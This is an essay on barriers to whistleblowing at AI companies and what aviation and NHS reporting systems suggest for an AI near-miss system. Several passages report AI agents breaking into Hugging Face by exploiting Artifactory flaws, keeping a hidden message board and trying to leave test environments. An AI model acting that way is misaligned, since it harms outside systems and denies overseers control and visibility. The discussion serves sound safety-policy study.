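Many AI researchers receive a large part of their pay in company shares. These usually vest over several years, and employees who leave forfeit any that have not vested. Even vested shares are hard to sell if the company is not publicly listed, because staff generally have to wait for it to arrange or approve a sale. An engineer who is rich on paper may therefore be unable to cash out before she reports a concern. A listing would make vested shares easier to sell, but she could still lose the unvested ones. Most of OpenAI's staff also work "at will", which means the company can dismiss them without a particular reason. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, they could lose lucrative future payouts if it did.

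An expected loss of $1.2 million understates how bad the risk is for someone whose wealth is nearly all in those shares. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts about equally. On that assumption, if the $2 million is 85 percent of the engineer's wealth, a 60 percent chance of losing it is as bad as a certain loss of $1.6 million, or about 68 percent of her wealth (1 − 0.15^0.6 ≈ 0.68).

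When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company was asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it. He refused, which put at risk about $2 million in vested equity. AIWI reports that this was 85 percent of his family's net worth. He then described his decision on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write.

A non-disparagement agreement of this kind is a gag agreement, a contract term that forbids or discourages reporting or criticism. It took effect just as OpenAI was losing its other means of pressure, because a company can't fire a former employee or deny him a promotion. It also removed most of the uncertainty about retaliation. An employee who speaks up has to guess how her manager will react, but Kokotajlo had reason to expect that he would lose the whole amount if he refused to sign.

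Most people in that position signed. According to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, such agreements had bound more than 500 former OpenAI employees for life, and only five had publicly confirmed their release. Former staff are valuable witnesses because they understand the company and no longer depend on it for a salary. Silencing them does a lot of damage to early warning, even if no current employee ever reads the agreement.

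The practice became a public scandal in May 2024, and OpenAI has since removed the policy, as The Information reports. In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get the company's permission before taking concerns to a regulator. US securities rules restrict such requirements. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar staff from reporting concerns to regulators.

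That October OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. Transformer found that the policy offered few specific guarantees and noted that reports go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. Koch thinks the policy reads well but could give insiders too much confidence, because people who have never studied such documents may miss the remaining risks.

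### The right to warn

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It asked the companies to commit to four things:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
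3. They would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The letter's requests address most of the terms in the model, though it did not ask for rewards. A ban on clawing back equity reduces *L*, and anonymity reduces *q*. Independent recipients may raise *p*, and a culture of open criticism should lower *C*.

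The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because somebody has to decide whether the other processes have failed. If employees decide, an impatient one could publish trade secrets after a week without an answer, but a company left to decide could keep its own process open indefinitely. The signers tried to address this by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

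Thirteen people signed the letter, six of them anonymously. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at one of the companies, according to AIWI's list. The other named signatories had left OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI's current staff apparently considered it too risky to sign by name, even though the letter disclosed no secrets.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied at the time that the company agreed rigorous debate was important, and pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and its board's safety committee. These measures meet part of the second request. But a company hotline does not give staff someone independent to report to, and they have to trust the company's promise of anonymity, which the signers had wanted to be able to verify.

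### Visas and a small job market

For some staff, the largest loss is the right to stay in the country. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals whose visas depend on their jobs. A worker on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A family might have to sell a home and take children out of school in that time. Compensation from a court two years later would not prevent any of this. Beri and Baker suggest giving foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which the US reserves for witnesses and informants. Their proposal is mainly meant for people outside the country, such as those who know about smuggled AI chips.

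Finding another sponsor is also harder when few companies do the same work. Koch estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems at frontier AI companies. Beri and Baker expect whistleblowing to do serious harm to a person's social life, because people in the industry see the same small circle at work and at weekends. They also note how much a career in the industry can be worth, citing a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

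Even in a small market, a critic can sometimes find work at another company, because the companies compete for the same researchers. Daniel Ziegler signed the 2024 letter by name as a former OpenAI researcher, and by July 2026 he was working at Anthropic. The six named people in AIWI's collection have fared very differently. Three have founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company he criticised. Lukasz Krupski won both of his legal cases after reporting safety concerns at Tesla, but received only about £10,000 in compensation and remains unemployed.

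The best-known dismissal is that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who took concerns about OpenAI's security to its board and later lost his job. Labenz says he was fired for going over his managers' heads, while Koch describes that as one reason among others. OpenAI has denied that the concerns led to his departure. Whatever the reason, a colleague with a similar concern may remember only that he went to the board and was fired. In Koch's survey, staff at one company were unsure whether they were allowed to approach the board.

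Insiders may also fear punishments that would be hard to prove. One of Koch's respondents expected subtle consequences for using the official channel, rather than dismissal. A researcher who gets less computing power for her experiments, or hears about a new project a month after everyone else, would struggle to show that her report was the cause.

### Leak investigations

Anonymity can reduce the chance of retaliation, but how much it protects a whistleblower depends on how many people could have been the source. According to AIWI, OpenAI used a version of ChatGPT to trace leaks by matching news articles to the staff who had access to the information in them.

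A search for a source can narrow quickly. Suppose 40 people had opened the first document that a newspaper quoted, and 30 had opened the second. If only three people had opened both, a source who felt safe among 40 people is now one of three suspects. Strict limits on access reduce the number of suspects from the start. If only eight people have seen a test result, each of them has little anonymity, and the most alarming results are often the most restricted.

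Companies have good reasons to look for leakers. A leaker may be selling trade secrets or helping a foreign government, and investigators cannot know the motive until they identify the leaker. But the search deters honest sources too. An employee who has raised a concern internally becomes an obvious suspect if the same concern later appears in the press, even if someone else leaked it. If she foresees this, she may not raise the concern even internally, and the company loses a warning it wants.

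Researchers who study AI staff have to plan around the same fear. A newer survey by AIWI and Coventry University asks staff at six companies about barriers to speaking up. AIWI advises participants to avoid work devices and networks, and lets them leave out their employer's name. This makes it harder to tell who is answering, so the questionnaire also asks about details that only someone inside these companies would know.

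### Speaking in numbers

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, AI company employees published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. The main worry is AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the public list from the same day, lists 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that the total had passed 1,300 by September.

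Each insider risks less when more people speak up together. Suppose a company would punish at most five signers of a letter, and each would lose $2 million in equity. With ten signers, each faces up to a 50 percent chance of punishment and an expected loss of up to $1 million, which makes the first ten hard to recruit. With 330 signers, those maximums fall to about 1.5 percent and $30,000. Signers also face less disapproval from colleagues, many of whom have signed too, and executives cannot easily dismiss 330 people as cranks.

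The petition was an easy test of this, however. Its signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the petition did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Signing also did not require full agreement. The Decoder quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

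Yet 267 of the 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have just wanted to avoid publicity. But if so many people prefer anonymity when signing a cautious statement that senior executives have also signed, accusing those executives in a warning must feel far more dangerous.

An earlier letter was a somewhat harder test, because its signers were telling their own employers how to handle a powerful customer. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged the two companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. But the dispute was already public, and the signers did not need to reveal anything they had learned at work.

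Collective pressure may also have had some effect. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, and links this partly to employees' growing concern. The incidents alone were probably reason enough, so it is hard to tell how much the petition contributed.

A specific danger is much harder to raise as a group than a general concern. Hundreds of people can sign a statement about the direction of the industry, but perhaps only five have seen a particular test result, and they may not be free to discuss it with anyone else. A company could have every member of a test team sign the report and record any disagreement in it. Each tester would have to give an opinion as a normal part of the job, and nobody would need to be the first to object.

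## Confidential error reporting in aviation

American pilots, mechanics and flight attendants routinely report near misses and mistakes, many of them their own. They send the reports to NASA, the US space agency, which also researches aviation. NASA generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The United States built this system after a crash that followed a near miss at the same place.

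### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before they reached the part of the approach where that height was safe. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia and all 92 people on board died.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. The pilots discovered this after landing and told United's new safety programme, which warned the airline's other pilots, according to the magazine Aviation Safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, also heard about the near miss, according to NASA. But there was no established way to get the lesson to other airlines quickly, and TWA's pilots knew nothing about it.

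The FAA started a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It offered to waive punishment for people who promptly reported incidents, except in cases such as crimes, accidents and gross negligence. It also promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them. William Reynard, who directed the system that replaced the FAA's, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that many in aviation were still wary because the agency collecting their reports could also suspend their licences.

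The FAA then asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone in aviation, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Reynard gives no figure for the FAA's own programme, so it is hard to say how much of the response was due to the switch to NASA.

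### One report's path through NASA

Suppose a first officer sets the wrong altitude and her plane descends 400 feet too low before the captain notices, but nothing else happens. That evening she spends about half an hour filling in NASA's online form. The top of the form, called the identification strip, holds her name and contact details.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. Both kinds are sent with the reporter's name. Reports that describe neither a crime nor an accident stay with NASA. If two crew members report the same event, the analysts combine their reports into one record.

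The analysts are mostly retired pilots, controllers and mechanics, though some still fly. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let them have continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

An analyst may then call the first officer to ask what she was doing when she set the altitude and whether the display was hard to read. NASA asks for a name so that analysts can make this call. The analyst may not call anyone else to check her story, and NASA does not verify the reports.

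After the analysis, NASA stamps the identification strip with the date and returns it to the person who filed the report. NASA keeps no copy, so the strip is the only proof that they sent it. The analyst deletes the names of people and companies from the report, and NASA destroys the original. As of 2021, nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current rules.

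If a report points to a hazard that could affect other crews, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can fix it. In 2023, for instance, it warned the FAA that pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that planes fly while they wait. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and gave a date for correcting the charts. Alerts are rare. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts.

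Some reports also go into a searchable public database, without names. About 13 percent did between 2008 and 2011, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and the programme's director at the time said that a flat budget limited the number. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, puts the cost of the whole system at about $3 million a year for an expected 126,000 reports, or roughly $24 each.

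NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. In the system's first three months, NASA sent 130 alerts and received responses to 108. An earlier edition of NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives a yearly response rate of only 24 to 36 percent between 1999 and 2006. Some recipients may have fixed the problem without replying, but then the people who reported it may never have learned they had helped. Reynard thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. NASA therefore sends a thank-you letter to each person who files a report and publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from the reports.

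Reynard admits that the number of accidents the system has prevented is unknown. But NASA can point to changes that drew on the reports, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight.

### The conditions of limited immunity

The first officer has two protections. The FAA may not use her report, or anything derived from it, to punish her, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. Lawyers call this use immunity. The FAA can still learn about the descent in another way, for example from a controller who saw it on radar, and open a case. She then needs the second protection, a waiver of the penalty, which Reynard calls transactional immunity. Under the current circular, it has four conditions:

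1. She broke the rule inadvertently and not deliberately.
2. The violation did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct showing that she lacks the qualifications or competence for her licence.
3. No FAA enforcement action has found her in violation of aviation law or regulations in the five years before the event.
4. She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have.

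If she meets all four conditions, the FAA may still record that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. The stamped strip is her proof for the fourth condition. Under the third, a finding that she broke a rule would prevent her from using the waiver again for five years. Reports alone do not trigger that limit, so she can report as many mistakes as she likes without losing her protection.

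The FAA narrowed the original waiver in 1979 after a dispute over whether it should exist at all. Reynard thought the narrower version saved the programme, because a regulator that also enforced the rules could not have kept the broad one for long. He also thought a reporting system could succeed without the waiver, but not without use immunity.

### The airlines' own programmes

NASA expects 126,000 reports a year. Airlines forward about 85 percent of them (107,100), so most people now report to their employer first, often through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), a voluntary scheme that an airline runs jointly with the FAA and usually a labour union.

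Each report goes to an event review committee with one representative each from the airline, the FAA and the union, according to the American Institutes for Research's *Best Practices for Airline Safety Event Review Committees*. The members must agree unanimously on how to respond. They might send a pilot for extra training or ask the airline to rewrite a confusing checklist. Under the FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020), the committee has discretion over late reports. A 2018 law requires it to start by presuming that a report is valid, according to the FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*.

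NASA won pilots' trust by withholding their names from the regulator. In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), the regulator sits on the committee that reviews reports but can't decide alone. Unlike NASA's analysts, the committee can check a pilot's account against the airline's records and arrange a remedy. Its decisions must be unanimous, which protects the pilot from a harsh regulator but could also let the airline's representative hold up an expensive fix.

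### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB's investigation compared the reports that people had filed before the collision with what radar and other equipment had recorded. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, and Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, give these figures for the area around the airport:

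| Source | What it counted | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Army pilots' safety reports | Near misses in the air | 0 |
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports, 2020–2024 | Close calls with helicopters | 1.5 |
| Radar, 2018–2025 | Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of an airliner | 5.6 |
| Cockpit collision-avoidance systems, 2023–2025 | Commands to a crew to climb or descend | 15 |
| Radar, 2018–2025 | Helicopters on two routes within 1,000 feet of an airliner | 65.6 |
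| FAA risk-detection system, 2021–2024 | Planes and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

These sources define a close encounter differently, so dividing one figure by another would not give a reporting rate. Many of the 390 encounters were probably legal and uneventful. But the table shows that nobody could have worked out from the voluntary reports how often aircraft came close together, and a safety officer relying on the Army's own reports would have concluded that they never did.

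Some helicopter crews made no report because they had noticed nothing. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system reacts to a helicopter that lacks one, the helicopter's pilot may never find out. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after it learned of its part in such events.

The number of reports also depends on things other than danger. NASA's total fell by 39 percent in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. An airline that starts to encourage reporting will receive more reports even if its flights are becoming safer. Reports are more useful for explaining why something happened than for measuring danger. In the years before the collision, they described communication problems with controllers, helicopters flying too high and the difficulty of handling helicopters and airliners from a single control position. All of these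 later came up in the investigation.

The FAA had most of this data, and its own controllers had proposed a remedy. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers from the airport's tower proposed moving or abolishing the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport. The group repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled hearing little from senior management about why the FAA did not adopt it. The group also asked the FAA to warn pilots by marking the most dangerous spots on their chart as "hotspots". The FAA refused because hotspots were "associated with ground or surface movement".

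A helicopter flying at the route's maximum height of 200 feet along the river's eastern shore could pass about 75 feet below an airliner landing on runway 33. The FAA's rules required it to review the route every year, but the agency could not show the NTSB that it had done any of these reviews. Its risk-detection system flagged 874 events near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none as a near collision. Forty-four days after the crash, the FAA removed that stretch of the route from its charts.

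The controllers had identified the place and the type of collision, and the FAA could have tested their concern against radar data it already had. The right warning is easy to pick out after a crash, and the FAA must receive many proposals it can reject without harm, but the NTSB concluded that the FAA had "multiple opportunities to identify the risk".

The investigation also shows the difference between reporting an error and challenging an employer. Controllers at the tower said they felt comfortable filing confidential reports, and their reporting programme received 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023. Yet some staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety issues. One specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. She then described harassment for resisting unsafe practices and said staff had failed to report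 some events as the rules required.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Error reporting works less well when the danger comes from a manufacturer's decisions. Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so few pilots could have reported a concern about it before the first crash. In November 2018, after that crash had killed 189 people, an American captain used NASA's system to complain that the manual was badly inadequate.

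People inside Boeing were better placed to spot the problem. Congressional investigators later disclosed that in 2015 an engineer had emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing still launched the plane with MCAS relying on one sensor at a time, and this weakness contributed to both crashes.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory near Seattle where Boeing built the 737, raised a different concern. In June 2018, more than four months before the first crash, he emailed the head of the 737 programme to recommend shutting down the production line. Parts were arriving late, employees were exhausted from overtime and were doing jobs out of order, and Pierson thought the resulting mistakes could make the planes unsafe. By Pierson's account, when they met the next month, he said the military would stop work over less, and the programme's head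 replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Pierson retired that August. After the first crash he wrote to Boeing's chief executive and then to its board, and the second crash happened within weeks of his letter to the board.

Boeing denies that conditions in the factory had anything to do with the crashes, and investigators put much of the blame on the design of MCAS. Ethiopia's investigators also blamed the sensor's failure on a production defect, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. Pierson may therefore have been right that the planes were unsafe but wrong about the main reason. An inspection prompted by his email might not have found the flaw in MCAS.

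NASA's system accepts reports from anyone, but it would have suited Pierson badly. He had no mistake of his own to report and no need for a waiver. An analyst would have removed Boeing's name, which was essential to his warning, and could not have called the factory to check what he said. He needed to report to someone with the power to inspect the production line and stop it.

Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA more control over this arrangement. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who do such work, and supervisors who interfere with them face fines. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems like MCAS and give staff a confidential way to report hazards. The act also extended the aviation whistleblower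 law, AIR21, to manufacturers' employees.

The new rules did not quickly make Boeing's staff confident about reporting. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act found that the company's several reporting systems confused employees, and that its structure still left room for retaliation against staff who did certification work.

### A near-miss system for AI

People who propose incident reporting for AI often cite aviation. Sean McGregor did so in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021), which introduced the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms from AI. The database relies largely on news reports, so it omits near misses known only inside a company. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), drew on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and computer security.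 They recommended combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public.

OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face break-in suggests what a near-miss system could add. Two groups of staff came across the agents' message board about a month apart. At NASA's pace, analysts would have screened a report from the first group within a week and could later have linked it to one from the second. The leaders who handled the security response in July might then have known about the board. But reports may not lead to action. Before the Washington collision, the FAA had far more data than this and did not act on it.

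The idea of a neutral receiver should transfer to AI fairly easily. The receiver would need analysts who understand AI development but do not work for AI companies or for a body that can punish them. Former AI researchers would be obvious candidates, but many still own shares in their old employers, so a rule like NASA's would have to cover shares as well as jobs. The receiver would also need strong security, because some reports would describe working ways to get around a model's safeguards.

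Removing names would protect AI staff less than it protects pilots. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports in February 2026, and an account of a plane 400 feet too low could have come from any of thousands of crews. Only a few companies build frontier models. If a report describes agents breaking out of a hacking test, people in the industry may be able to guess the company, and managers there can look up who had access to the logs. The receiver could make the source harder to identify by publishing only general lessons, which would leave out useful detail, or by waiting until several companies had reported something similar, which would delay the warning.

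The waiver of penalties is harder to copy because AI engineers have no licence to lose. They are more likely to fear losing their jobs, their shares or their access to a model, and a regulator's promise not to fine them would protect none of these. A better precedent is the confidential reporting system that NASA also runs for American rail workers. It operates under agreements between the rail regulator and individual companies, and it protects workers from punishment by their employer as well as from fines. NASA expects it to receive about 4,000 reports a year at a cost of about $3 million, or $750 per report. AI companies could sign similar agreements. They might also want use immunity, which would prevent a regulator from using a near-miss report as evidence against the company that sent it.

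Aviation's conditions would need some adjustment for AI. An engineer who mistakenly left a test computer connected to the internet could qualify for a waiver, much as a pilot can. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably fall under the exceptions for crimes and accidents and go to the authorities with names attached. In many AI near misses, though, the model does something unexpected and no person has made an obvious mistake. The people who saw it may care more about whether anyone will read their report than about immunity.

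Aviation also benefits from many operators sharing the same hazards. The United crew's near miss mattered to TWA because both airlines flew the same approach to Dulles. Frontier AI companies build different models and are more secretive about them, but they share some hazards. Other companies also use Artifactory, the commercial product whose flaws OpenAI's agents exploited. The closest match to airlines may be the thousands of businesses that use the same model. If an agent deletes one customer's files after misreading a common instruction, a quick alert could help the others avoid the same loss.

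Unlike the aviation industry in 1976, AI companies can record almost everything their models do. They could search these logs automatically to count how often agents try to leave a test environment, which voluntary reports cannot measure. Staff could then explain in their reports why a particular attempt succeeded, for instance because someone had switched off a safeguard to save time.

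## Speaking up about patient safety in hospitals

NASA can take confidential reports from pilots because it is independent of the airlines. England's National Health Service (NHS) has relied more on people inside its organisations. Every NHS trust, which runs hospitals or other health services, must have a Freedom to Speak Up guardian whom staff can approach with any concern. The policy grew out of two hospital scandals, the first at Bristol, where an anaesthetist spent more than five years trying to get someone to act.

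### Stephen Bolsin's warnings at Bristol

Stephen Bolsin became a consultant anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in September 1988. He soon noticed that children's heart operations took longer there than at the London hospital he used for comparison, and that the children spent longer on the bypass machine, which does the work of the heart and lungs. He worried that the extra time was affecting how many survived.

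A public inquiry later showed he had been right to worry. According to the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Final Report*, between 30 and 35 more children under the age of one died after open-heart surgery there from 1991 to 1995 than in a typical English unit. The death rate was probably double the national rate, and the mix of cases could not explain the difference.

The hospital had its own figures throughout. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns* gives these death rates for heart surgery on children under one. Some of the national rates are for slightly earlier years.

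| Year | Bristol | National |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 26.5% | 21.8% |
| 1988 | 37.9% | 22% |
| 1989/90 | 37.5% | 18.8% |
| 1990 | 12.8% | 15.8% |
| 1991 | 30% | 15.8% |

Each year included only a small number of operations, so a surgeon could blame a bad year on a few difficult cases, and the results for 1990 even looked good. The doctors knew this, so they pooled figures from several years, which by 1989 already showed consistently poor results.

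Bolsin took his concerns to many people, including these:

| Date | Whom he told | What that person did |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1989 | The professor of anaesthesia | Advised him to keep a record |
| August 1990 | John Roylance, who ran the hospital | Telephoned him about a different point in his letter |
| Autumn 1991 | The medical director of another Bristol hospital | Wrote to the Royal College of Surgeons the following July |
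| November 1993 | The clinical director of cardiac services | Questioned some of the figures and asked him to check them |
| December 1993 | An official at the Department of Health | Contacted the hospital's director of surgery |
| July 1994 | Another official at the department | Filed the data without looking at it, and asked the hospital for reassurance |

The 1990 letter was mainly about the hospital's application to become a self-governing trust. It also mentioned that the death rate for the youngest children was among the highest in the country, but Roylance did not read that as a request for an investigation. Bolsin told the inquiry that the surgeon James Wisheart then rebuked him at a meeting for taking the matter to outsiders. Wisheart denied that the meeting took place.

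The operations also continued after the magazine Private Eye ran six articles criticising the unit in 1992. A parent whose child was about to have surgery there read some of the articles and raised concerns, which an NHS official passed on to Roylance. Wisheart, one of the two surgeons whose results were in question, drafted the reply, which indicated that Bristol's results were good.

Bolsin did not always make his case well. Some of his figures contained an error, for which he later apologised, and he kept his data from the surgeons because he feared losing access to further data. In April 1994 a colleague arranged a dinner with Wisheart, Bolsin and the professor of cardiac surgery, and asked whether anyone had concerns about the children's service. Neither Bolsin nor the professor answered. Three days later Wisheart told the trust's board that the unit was getting excellent results with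 children.

Officials outside the hospital also failed to put the evidence together. Norman Halliday was medical secretary to the national group that oversaw specialist services. When a Welsh professor's letter criticised the quality of care at Bristol in 1986, Halliday felt unable to pursue it because it came with no evidence. In 1992 he received Bristol's death rates but did not act on them, because nobody had told him they showed a problem. The group thought the Royal College of Surgeons or the health authorities were monitoring quality, while the college thought the group or the hospital was doing it.

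In January 1995, nine doctors met to decide whether to operate the next day on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday. All agreed there was no clinical reason to wait, but Bolsin objected on other grounds. Wisheart knew that Roylance was considering an independent review of the service but did not mention it. Joshua died after the operation, and outside experts began their review within weeks.

The inquiry, which reported in 2001, described a "club culture" in which a few individuals held too much control. It found that the chief executive had let staff know they should not bring him problems, but it did not blame bad people. It also found that the hospital was "awash with data". Better figures alone would probably not have saved many children, because nobody had both the figures and a duty to act on them.

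### Mid Staffordshire and the Francis review

Between 2005 and 2009, patients at the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust received very poor care. Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries into it. His *Press Statement* on the second says that hundreds of people suffered unnecessarily in a system that ignored warning signs and put cost control ahead of patients. The *Executive Summary of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Report*, a short account by ELFT, another NHS trust, mainly blames Mid Staffordshire's board for not listening enough to patients and staff and not correcting problems it had heard about.

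Officials had examined the Mid Staffordshire trust when it applied for more independence, and local scrutiny committees had found nothing systematically wrong. The *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013) attributes the discovery of the trust's problems partly to its death rates but mainly to a determined group of patients and relatives who kept complaining. Staff were much closer to the problems, but their warnings did not bring them to light.

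The government then asked Francis why NHS staff found it so hard to raise concerns. More than 600 people and 43 organisations wrote to his Freedom to Speak Up Review (2015), and over 19,500 staff answered its surveys. Most of those who wrote in described bad experiences, as one would expect when people choose whether to contribute. Francis accepted that NHS staff raise and resolve concerns every day, but the accounts were so consistent, and so many of the cases recent, that he thought the whole service needed to change.

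Two reasons for silence stood out: fear that speaking up would damage a person's career, and a belief that it would achieve nothing. These correspond to *q* and *p*, respectively, in the earlier model of an insider's decision. Francis also pointed out that the NHS can act almost as a monopoly employer, so a nurse it shuts out may have nowhere else to work.

Francis wanted raising concerns to become routine. He proposed that trusts investigate a concern and establish the facts before considering discipline. He also proposed putting a board member responsible for safety, rather than the personnel department, in charge of the process. He saw no need to pay people for reporting.

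He also wanted trusts to use the same procedure for incident reports and protected disclosures. This suits hospitals, where many concerns could be about either an error or the employer. A nurse who reports that her ward was two people short last night may be describing one bad shift or a decision by the board to save money, and she should not have to work out which before she speaks. But if the board did make that decision, it also controls the procedure that handles her report.

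### How guardians handle a concern

Sir Robert Francis's review proposed a guardian in every NHS organisation to give staff independent advice and make sure that managers handle cases properly (Glynn, *Sir Robert Francis' Review of Whistleblowing Processes in the NHS*, 2015). The government agreed to place one in each trust, with a national officer based at the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services (Health Foundation, *The Freedom to speak up review in 'Learning not blaming'*). By 2025 there were more than 1,300 guardians (National Guardian's Office, *Annual Report 2025*, 2025).

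Suppose the nurse on the short-staffed ward has told her manager twice and nothing has changed. She goes to the guardian, who asks whether she wants to keep her name confidential. They agree on who should hear about the problem, perhaps the director of nursing. The guardian passes the concern on, later checks what the director has done, and tells the nurse. The guardian also records the case without her name and asks her whether she would speak up again.

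If the director does nothing, the guardian can go to the chief executive or the board. Francis meant guardians to hold a board to account if it lost sight of the safety issue, according to pharmaphorum's *NHS 'whistleblower' report calls for change of culture*. The nurse or the guardian can also raise the matter outside the hospital, with the Care Quality Commission or NHS England, which runs the health service nationally.

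A guardian cannot hire more nurses, close a ward or reverse a dismissal, and does not normally investigate the concern. The national officer had little more power. The law-firm commentary on Procurement Portal notes that Francis did not intend the post to have binding powers. The system therefore depends on persuading managers to act.

### More cases and less confidence

Guardians' caseload grew more than fivefold in eight years. These figures come from the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026). In the last two columns, detriment means the person felt they had suffered for speaking up. The final figure covers only people who gave feedback.

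| Year | Cases | About patient safety or quality | Involving detriment | Would speak up again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 32.0% | 5.1% | – |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 23.0% | 3.4% | 85.3% |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 18.8% | 4.2% | 85.3% |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 | 18.7% | 4.0% | 79.8% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | 17.8% | 2.9% | 79.6% |
| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 17.5% | 2.9% | 75.9% |

Staff use the guardians, and only about one case in eight is now raised anonymously. Cases about patient safety fell as a share of the total but almost tripled in number, from 2,266 to 6,618. Most of the growth came from other problems. In 2025/26, 41 percent of cases involved inappropriate attitudes or behaviour and 41 percent involved workers' own safety or wellbeing, though one case can fall into several categories.

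In the office's 2025 report, a minister took the low share of cases involving detriment as a sign of progress. That share is far below the retaliation rate of 57 to 67 percent among Beri and Baker's famous whistleblowers, which probably overstates the usual risk. But the guardians' figures may understate it, because they leave out anyone too frightened to approach a guardian and may miss punishment that comes after a case has closed. The risk for an ordinary staff member with a serious concern probably lies between the two rates.

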